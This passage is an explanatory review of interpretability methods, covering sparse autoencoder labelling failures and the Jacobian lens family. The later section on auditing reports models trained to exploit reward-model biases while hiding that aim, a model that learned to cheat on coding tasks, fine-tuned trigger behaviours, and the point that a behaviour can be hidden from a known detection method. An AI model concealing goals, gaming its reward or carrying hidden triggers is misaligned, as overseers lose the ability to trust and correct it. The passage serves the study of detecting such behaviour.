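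The other problem is that a difference between activations can weaken features as well as strengthen them, while the autoencoder allows only positive strengths. Of the features that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without corrigible answers, and the autoencoder can't show these reductions directly.

The autoencoder may also represent a decrease in one feature as an increase in another. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the steering vector is (0, −2), which weakens feature 2 by 2. Its dot products with the three features are 0, −2 and 1.6, so the top-1 autoencoder outputs feature 3, although only feature 2 was changed. Mayne and colleagues found a real case in which the steering vector weakened feature 14004, but the autoencoder gave that feature a strength of zero and activated feature 3517 instead. Feature 3517 rarely fires on either kind of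 prompt, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82.

The function vectors that Nadaf studied are also differences between average activations, so they can be misread in the same ways. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on each set of activations and then subtracting the feature strengths. If feature 2 fires at 1 on the first set and 3 on the second, the difference is −2, as it should be. The autoencoder then processes only the kind of vector it was trained on, but each comparison includes two reconstruction errors instead of one.

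## Why do many features have no reliable name?

Some features respond to a clear pattern that the label misses. Others have no single pattern, so no short label would be accurate. Better labelling helps only with the first kind. For the second, researchers would have to change the autoencoder.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, estimated how common each case is. They took all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and collected labels for each from three different language models. Three researchers who had worked with such features then compared the labels with texts that activate the features. Each researcher put between 85 and 106 features into a final category by hand, and classifiers that learned from these decisions sorted the rest:

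| Verdict | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Labels miss a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| No coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On these figures, bad labels account for only 10% to 16% of the failures, but the figures are rough. One of the paper's authors, with help from a language model, rechecked 233 of the features more slowly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' decisions agreed with this second check at 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' decisions at only 0.23 to 0.29, although the 233 features were harder than average.

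The researchers also judged a feature's coherence only from the texts that activate it. A feature can fire on an odd mixture of texts and still have a clear effect on the output. Kim and colleagues concede that such features may need their own category. The reported share of features with no coherent pattern may therefore be too high.

### Labels that nobody tested

A labelling model usually names a feature by guessing what a few activating texts have in common, without testing the guess. Kim and colleagues distinguish labels that miss a spelling pattern, such as a shared word fragment, from labels that miss a topic or tone. One of their researchers found the spelling patterns easier to overlook.

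*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets language models run experiments on a feature before choosing a label. The system starts with the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model being studied, and measures how strongly the feature activates. It then accepts the label, rejects it, revises it, or tries another text. If it accepts several labels, the final description includes them all.

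One feature in Qwen3-4B had a label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature didn't fire on either, so the revised label covers only "can't". A feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on locks, programming constructs that stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Tests showed that it doesn't fire on "He turned the lock on the door", a limit missing from the old label.

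Han and colleagues compared their labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website of features, for ten features in each of four layers of three models. In one test, a model wrote new texts from each label, and the score depended on whether those texts activated the feature. The new labels raised the score from 0.12 to 0.67 at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the largest gain, but only from 0.12 to 0.23 at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. This test favours the new method because it closely resembles the experiments that produced the new labels. The other test measured how well a label predicts activations on existing texts. Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.52 to 0.70, and the new ones scored 0.65 to 0.83.

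The method isn't limited to single tokens, but it takes much more compute than asking a model for a label once, and it still describes only what activates a feature.

### Labels that ignore the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels also describe a feature's effects. They steered a model with the labelled feature and with two random features, one at a time, and generated 12 short texts for each. A judge model received the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set produced with the labelled feature. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

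For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using labels based on activating texts, and 56.5% of the time using labels based on projecting the feature onto the vocabulary. A third method, which set the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose logits changed most, produced labels that scored 54.9%. Unlike projection, this method includes the effects of later layers.

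The order reversed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe inputs. A model used each label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average. Labels based on activating texts passed for about 57% of the same Gemma features. The pass rate rose to 66.9% when the labelling model was given both the activating texts and the projected tokens, so evidence about outputs can also improve a description of inputs. Even the best combinations passed the output test only about two thirds of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe that test as fairly noisy, which may explain some of the failures.

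Some features may also lack a reliable name because they mainly affect later attention heads instead of promoting words. According to Liu and Deng, such a feature can change what information those heads select for a position, or how strongly later positions attend to that position.

When a feature has no coherent token list, its top tokens are a poor guide to what it does. In Liu and Deng's ablations, removing such a feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.8 to 7.1 for features with a coherent list.

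A feature can also respond to different tokens from those it promotes. Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder direction, which determines when it fires, with the vectors that the model assigns to input tokens. Many features in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where coherent lists of output tokens are rare, matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. So an early feature that has no clear name under the logit lens may still be one that detects a particular word.

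*Query Lens*, a method by Lee and colleagues, uses the encoder direction to find tokens that activate a feature and the decoder direction to find tokens that the feature promotes. It also includes indirect effects through later blocks. Lee and colleagues report that the method gives coherent token lists for features that remain uninterpretable under the logit lens.

The result is still a list of tokens, as it is with projection and with setting a feature to a high value. All three methods give a better account of what a feature does, but they again limit that account to tokens. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead turns the decoder direction into a written explanation.

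### Features that stay silent when they should fire

A label can fit every text that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may not activate on other texts that fit the label. Someone who uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" to screen a chatbot's input wants it to activate on all harmful requests, but can't tell from its activating texts whether it does.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels, so that a bad label couldn't cause a failure. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short activating passages and asked for ten similar new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials they also included existing labels in the request, but the new texts activated the features less often. They suspect the labels were too general.

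They applied the test to an autoencoder with a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the features they tested did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

To test whether the new texts were just poor imitations, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real passages, and gave the same rating to 83% of other real activating passages. So in most of these cases, the feature did not activate on a text that people would expect to activate it.

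Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that didn't fire on shortened versions of texts that had activated them. This excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoders.

### Splitting and absorption

Some of these failures to activate are a predictable result of how autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word.

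One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has a feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Researchers call this *splitting*, and it is common in larger autoencoders, where a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Splitting does little to make features harder to name, because each resulting feature has a clear name of its own.

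*Absorption* is more harmful. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is (1, 0), and the one for "short" is (1, 1) because "short" also starts with S. Two different pairs of features can rebuild both activations perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
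| Direction of feature B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths for "sun" | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| Strengths for "short" | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1.41 |
| Total strength for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The separate features are easier to understand, but absorption has the lower penalty. Limiting the number of active features also favors absorption, because "short" then activates one feature instead of two. Feature A therefore appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short".

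This works only because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four invented concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

They found the same thing in a real autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The cosine similarity between feature 1085's direction and that of a probe for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as feature 6510 does.

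To test whether the model uses the first-letter information in feature 1085, Chanin and colleagues had it name the first letter of "short". Ablating this feature lowered the score of the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the model gets the first letter from a feature that anyone would label "short".

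Both labels in this example are reasonable but incomplete. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" would be more accurate, but someone would have to find the exception first, and there may be many. Agents that test labels could find some of them, but that wouldn't make the feature detect every word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features, and no setting eliminated it. They probably undercount it, because they include only cases in which the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly activates in its place.

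Kim and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma-2-9B. One feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looks accurate until one compares the two features. The researchers placed only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features in this category, but they compared only features with fairly similar directions. An absorbing feature may share only a small part of its direction with the general feature, so they may have missed many such cases.

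The proposed remedies change how the autoencoder is trained. Chanin and colleagues suggest methods that account for concepts that contain other concepts, or that split features further with a second autoencoder, but didn't test whether these fix absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder was meant to solve problems that come with size, but Tian and colleagues found that its features also became less sensitive as it grew.

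### Features that depend on chance

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If its features correspond to concepts in the model, another run with different random numbers should find the same features. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order and changed only the starting numbers. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

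A feature counted as found again if another autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

Unstable features fired more often on fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable features fired more often on phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. Labels for stable features also predicted activations better than labels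 for unstable ones.

Stable features also contributed more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, but removing the stable ones still worsened the predictions considerably more.

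The unstable features together occupy much the same space from run to run, so they shouldn't be dismissed as noise. For example, if a model uses a plane within its activation space, one autoencoder may describe points on the plane with features that point north and east, while another uses features that point north-east and south-east. Both descriptions can work, even though they share no features. A label for the "north-east" feature would partly describe an arbitrary choice of axes.

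Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data. They made 80 directions that could point anywhere and 20 that all lay in one plane, then trained several autoencoders on sums of a few directions at a time. The autoencoders recovered the 80 directions almost perfectly every time, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable features, but not that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

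The choice of autoencoder greatly affects how stable the features are. With an L1 penalty and about 62 active features, only 0.3% of the features were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the version with exactly 64 active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often across several runs, then trained them briefly. These were more stable than an ordinary autoencoder and reconstructed activations almost as well, but building one requires training several autoencoders first.

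Such an autoencoder doesn't supply names, but it makes names worth more, because another researcher could find the same feature and check the label.

### Interpretable features in an untrained model

Good labels do not show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, because an autoencoder can also produce them for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models of many sizes with autoencoders trained on versions of those models with random parameters. In many settings, the labels and reconstructions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

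Labels for a random network's features can score very well, likely in part because the network still receives real text. It turns a given word into similar vectors whenever the word occurs, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. A label that names the word would then score very well, even though the network can't do anything with the word.

Heap and colleagues conclude from this result that a good average label score can't establish that features in trained models are meaningful. The result doesn't show that those features are meaningless, though it is sometimes hard to reconcile with their success. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random model and measure how abstract the features are.

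Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and again many labels scored well. But the share of stable features, meaning those that reappear across training runs, was far smaller than for the trained GPT-2, where it stayed large across a wide range of thresholds. Stability therefore distinguishes the trained model from the random one, which label scores alone would not do. However, a feature can reappear in every run and still have a bad label, and absorption could also recur because the training objective favours it every time.

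### Building names into the autoencoder

All the labels discussed so far come after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, instead trained an autoencoder whose features have names from the start. Each feature's name is the token whose input vector is closest to the feature's direction. The training objective rewards features for being close to some token:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_t \cos(d_i, e_t)$$

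Here *L*_rec is the reconstruction error, *m* is the number of features, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *e*ₜ is the input vector of token *t*. The constant λ determines how strongly training pulls the features towards tokens.

In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their token's vector. In an ordinary autoencoder, the similarities were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and no feature reached 0.8. The two autoencoders reconstructed activations equally well. The features needed to be able to differ slightly from their token's vector. When Zhang and colleagues forced every feature to equal that vector exactly, the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation for every text.

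The percentages should be interpreted with some care because they count every feature in the dictionary, including any that seldom or never fire. Training can move such a feature onto a token while barely affecting the reconstruction. When features did fire, their names sometimes fit the text. For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the active features in GPT-2 included "located", "Street" and "corner".

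The method worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B. With a stronger pull, 92.8% of the features in the first layer matched a token, but the match was weaker in the middle layers and broke down in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues note that the output vectors might be better anchors there, since Llama uses different vectors for reading and writing tokens.

This repair brings back the token limit more directly than any other. A feature for "black hole" can only be called "black", "hole" or some other single token, and the training moves features towards directions that have such names. Different features can also share a name. In the first layer of Llama, 119,016 matching features had only 77,371 different names. Zhang and colleagues warn that a name of this kind "is not a feature explanation". Researchers can start from the name, but they still have to check when the feature fires and what it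 does.

### Are features with better labels more useful?

A high label score is weak evidence that a feature is useful. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between label scores and sensitivity, partly because of errors in the label scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several scores based on activating texts correlated *negatively* with a score based on interventions. So a label can become better at predicting when a feature fires without becoming a better guide to steering.

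In the seed experiments, stable features had better labels and also mattered more for the model's predictions, so label quality and usefulness can go together across groups of features. But this doesn't justify choosing a single feature by its label score, especially since features from a random network can also score well.

Some tasks need more reliable labels than others. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025) treats features as tags for texts. The researchers ran collections of text through a model and its autoencoder, and used the features that fired to compare the collections, find correlations, group similar texts and search for particular properties. When they compared the outputs of several leading models, they found that Grok 4 was more careful than the others to state its assumptions and consider different interpretations of a question.

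This use avoids several of the problems above. The tags describe the text, so it doesn't matter much whether the model relies on a feature or how the feature affects the output. A feature that misses some relevant texts can still reveal a difference between two large collections, as long as it misses them about equally often in both. The researchers can also read the texts to check whether the difference is real. A large set of features is useful here because nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

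The same feature would be far less suitable as an alarm. A feature that fires on nine out of ten deceptive answers may be good enough to show that one model deceives users more than another. But someone who relies on it to catch every deceptive answer will miss one in ten, and won't be able to tell which ones from the feature's label or activating texts.

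## Can a better lens read more than the logit lens?

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers did nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which accounts for those layers. It measures how changes in an activation affect the model's present and later outputs, and averages this effect over many texts. The J-lens finds intermediate steps that the logit lens and the tuned lens miss, but it still returns a list of tokens from the same vocabulary.

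### From one prompt's effect to an average

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the later layers, and attention can spread it to later positions. If it is small enough, its effect on a final vector is nearly proportional to its size, so a matrix of slopes describes it. Each entry says how much one coordinate of the final vector changes for each unit of change in one coordinate at layer ℓ. This matrix is the *Jacobian*, and the J-lens uses its average:

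$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, over starting positions *t*, and over the present and later positions *t*′. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

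The logit lens is the special case in which *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

In the invented model, the logit lens misread the middle-layer vector (7, −5, 1) as "krone" because a later layer reverses the sign of the second coordinate. That layer's Jacobian multiplies the second coordinate by −1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so *J* turns the vector into (7, 5, 1). The J-lens therefore gives "peso" the same probability as the model does, 66%.

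That Jacobian is the same for every prompt, but a real model's Jacobian varies with the prompt. A single prompt's Jacobian mixes what an activation generally makes the model likely to say with what it makes the model say in that prompt. Suppose that, in a prompt about currencies, adding one unit along a Mexico direction raises the logit of "peso" by 2 and that of "Mexico" by 0.5. In 99 other prompts, it raises "Mexico" by 0.5 and leaves "peso" unchanged. The first prompt's Jacobian would rank "peso" higher, but the average effect is 0.5 for "Mexico" and only 0.02 for "peso". Averaging keeps the word that the activation makes the model likely to say across contexts, even when the model is about to say something else.

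A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the J-lens multiplies the whole activation by it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why this can work, partly using Stein's lemma. Under this lemma, if *x* follows a normal distribution, the average slope of a function of *x* equals the slope of its best-fitting straight line. For *x*³ and a standard normal distribution, both slopes are 3. But if *x* is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, while the best line has a slope of 1. The J-lens should therefore be close to the best linear reading when activations are roughly normally distributed, but can differ from it when they aren't.

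According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, fitting the lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension for each prompt, but it only has to be done once per model. After that, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on just ten prompts beat the other two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used for most of their experiments.

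### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a word that was neither in the text nor its next prediction. They scored each lens by how high it ranked this word at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for arithmetic, rhymes, typing errors and questions in other languages.

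On one multi-step prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in the first 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

The tuned lens skips steps because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. An early activation may reveal only that a colour is coming. The best match is then the most likely colour, so the tuned lens favours that colour over "Mars". In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely through its constant vector *b*. On two of the six sets, the next token was only a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate words.

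Ranking the lenses by how well they predict the next token nearly reverses the order. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor test of how well a lens reads intermediate steps, and ablation is more informative. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word.

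The advantage depends on depth. None of the three lenses gives meaningful readings in the first third of the model. The J-lens has its largest advantage between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model. After that, the logit lens starts to return many of the same words, and in the last few layers all three return the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "quite useful in practice".

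A later test on a smaller model found a narrower gap. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts, each worded in five ways. For 29 answers in which the model accepted the falsehood, they checked whether the true name was among each lens's top ten tokens in layers 19 to 29. The J-lens found it in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21 of those 25, but a difference of four cases could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

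The cutoff also matters. In those four cases, the true name ranked eighth or ninth under the J-lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, so a top-25 list would have shown it under both. Layers 19 to 29 cover roughly 61% to 94% of the model's depth, where Gurnee and colleagues also found the two lenses converging. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the J-lens listed competing painters at 16% of the depth, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two readings were almost identical.

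In Minerva, the two lenses worked about equally well for interventions. Removing the false name's J-lens direction restored the correct answer in 13 of 25 cases, and removing its unembedding direction did so in 12. This conflicts with Barez and colleagues' view that the logit lens offers little for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues found a larger gap in Claude, which may come from the model, the layers or how they measured the effect. For someone who only wants to remove a word's influence in late layers, fitting a J-lens may not be worth the effort.

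### A small part with a large effect

The rows of W_U *J* are the *J-lens vectors*, one for each token. Each vector points in the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output its token. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the model has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can reach any point in the activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. Their *J-space* contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and subtracting it leaves the rest of the activation.

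In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improved the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what a random set of the same size explained. By this measure, a short list of tokens leaves most of the activation undescribed.

The researchers wanted to know whether that small part mattered out of proportion to its size. To get a vector for a concept, they took the average activation before the answer to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of this vector's variance. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item for another.

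For two J-lens vectors, the exchange works as follows. Let the columns of *V* be the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". The researcher computes how much of each the activation contains, swaps the two amounts, and leaves everything else unchanged:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse of *V*, written *V*⁺, finds the two amounts even though the vectors aren't at right angles. If *c* is (3, 0.5), it becomes (0.5, 3), and the model reports having thought of rugby.

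The researchers did the same with the J-space part of each concept vector and with the remainder, after scaling both to the same size. A trial succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five predictions. In a second experiment, they asked the model two-step questions and swapped the unspoken middle step, for example China for France. These trials succeeded only if the model's top prediction was the answer that fits the new step.

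| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59% and 5% arises partly because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output words, so changing those directions ought to change which word the model outputs. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the replaced word isn't the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

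Swapping the middle step (here "spider") took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer (here "8"). If the "spider" vector already contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth, so the model was still using the middle step to compute the answer. In a set of 50 such questions, swapping the J-lens vectors produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

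The last row of the table helps explain the remainder's successes. When Gurnee and colleagues stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, most of those successes disappeared, so the remainder had apparently worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

### What the model uses but the list doesn't show

A small part of the activation therefore strongly influences what the model reports and some of its reasoning, so a token list is more useful than its share of the variance suggests. Other tasks hardly depend on that part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote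 fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in both cases, so reading the activations alone couldn't show which task relied on it.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the token list. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right column, although no number appeared in the J-lens readings. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had tracked the line's length in both cases, but the length appeared in the token list only when the researchers asked about it.

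In another experiment, the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine it was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved, although real Python code moved it a lot. By contrast, past-tense sentences shifted the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A word near the top can therefore describe something the model is imagining, and a low-ranked word can name a property that the rest of the activation represents clearly.

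Much of what the list leaves out would probably not interest someone checking a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues projected sparse autoencoder features through the J-lens and looked for those that favoured a few tokens. Excluding features that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% qualified at any layer. Many of the others track grammar or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But autoencoder features divide the activation imperfectly, and the experiment on line length shows that what the list leaves out includes information that affects the output.

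The vocabulary limit may explain some failures of the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar topics, the answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 trials. With number words, the same procedure failed in all 48 trials, though doubling its strength helped in some categories. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than those of the number tokens.

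The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. Several words may also stand for a single thought. After the model had read eight animal names, the list contained many animal words that the model hadn't read yet, which together seem to represent the category. When the model read unrelated words instead, only about six of the words read so far were present at once, even counting all the middle layers.

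It is still unclear what the first third of the model contains. It may hold nothing that the model could put into words yet, or the average Jacobian may be too crude that far from the output. To test whether something changes at about 38% of the depth, the researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries and placed the mixture after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% onwards, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary is probably a property of the model. The measurement doesn't show whether a different lens could read something in the earlier layers.

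### Looking for what training has added

A lens is most useful to an auditor when it reveals something absent from the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model concealed its aim of pleasing these systems. Gurnee and colleagues read its activations at the start of its answers to three kinds of prompt: unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", ones that might trigger a bias, and questions about the model itself.

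The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens for all three kinds of prompt, none of which hinted at the model's hidden aim. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without that aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would find them among words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and "bias" alone could also suggest a concern with fairness. The two words point to a topic, but the auditor would still have to work out that the model was trying to please its scoring system.

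The researchers also compared four stages in the training of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. On an ordinary request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the later stages but not in the first. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They are therefore better evidence of what training put into the model than of how it behaves.

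*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, argues that the J-lens could become a standard auditing tool with some more work, although it may not help in any given investigation. One problem is that the Jacobian at some positions points to tokens that have little to do with the activation, and an ordinary average includes this noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed a variant, the J++-lens, to reduce this noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each one, and combines them with positive or negative weights:

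$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

It chooses the weights so that the lens reveals known intermediate steps, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The method also changes the backward pass so that errors don't build up as much across layers. The lens is still one matrix per layer, so readings take the same compute as before, but fitting the lens requires questions with known intermediate steps.

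Since those questions determine the weights, similar questions would make a weak test. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead tested the lens on hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to Qwen3.5-4B. One fine-tuned model, for example, mentions whales whenever a secret string appears in the prompt. The researchers subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, found the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream, and decoded these directions through each lens. For the whale model, a good reading would have "whale" near the top of the decoded tokens.

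With the J++-lens, a word for the hidden behaviour reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. It ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and higher than with the J-lens in 11. The J-lens improved the typical rank within single layers in 10 settings, but rarely improved the rank over all layers combined, because it also ranked the same unrelated tokens higher in many layers. So the noise that the J++-lens was meant to reduce seems to matter in practice.

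When the researchers decoded differences between the two models' activations instead, both lenses helped with a fixed reply and with the whales, but not with a model that complied with harmful requests, a behaviour that no single word describes. The scores also depend on having the right word in advance, which an auditor wouldn't know. Someone who anticipates a particular method can also hide a behaviour from it.

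### From tokens to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues couldn't extend the J-lens directly to expressions longer than one token. The probability of "blackmail" depends on what follows its first token, "black", so there is no single logit whose slope they could measure. They tried two other methods.

The first, the *template lens*, starts with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, a model writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear, without using the word itself. The researchers run the passages through the model they are studying and average its final activations. If *μ_w* is this average for the word *w*, *μ* the average over all words, and Σ the covariance of the activations, the word's direction is

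$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the word, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. By Stein's lemma, this direction would approximate the average slope if the activations were normally distributed, so it serves much the same purpose as a J-lens vector.

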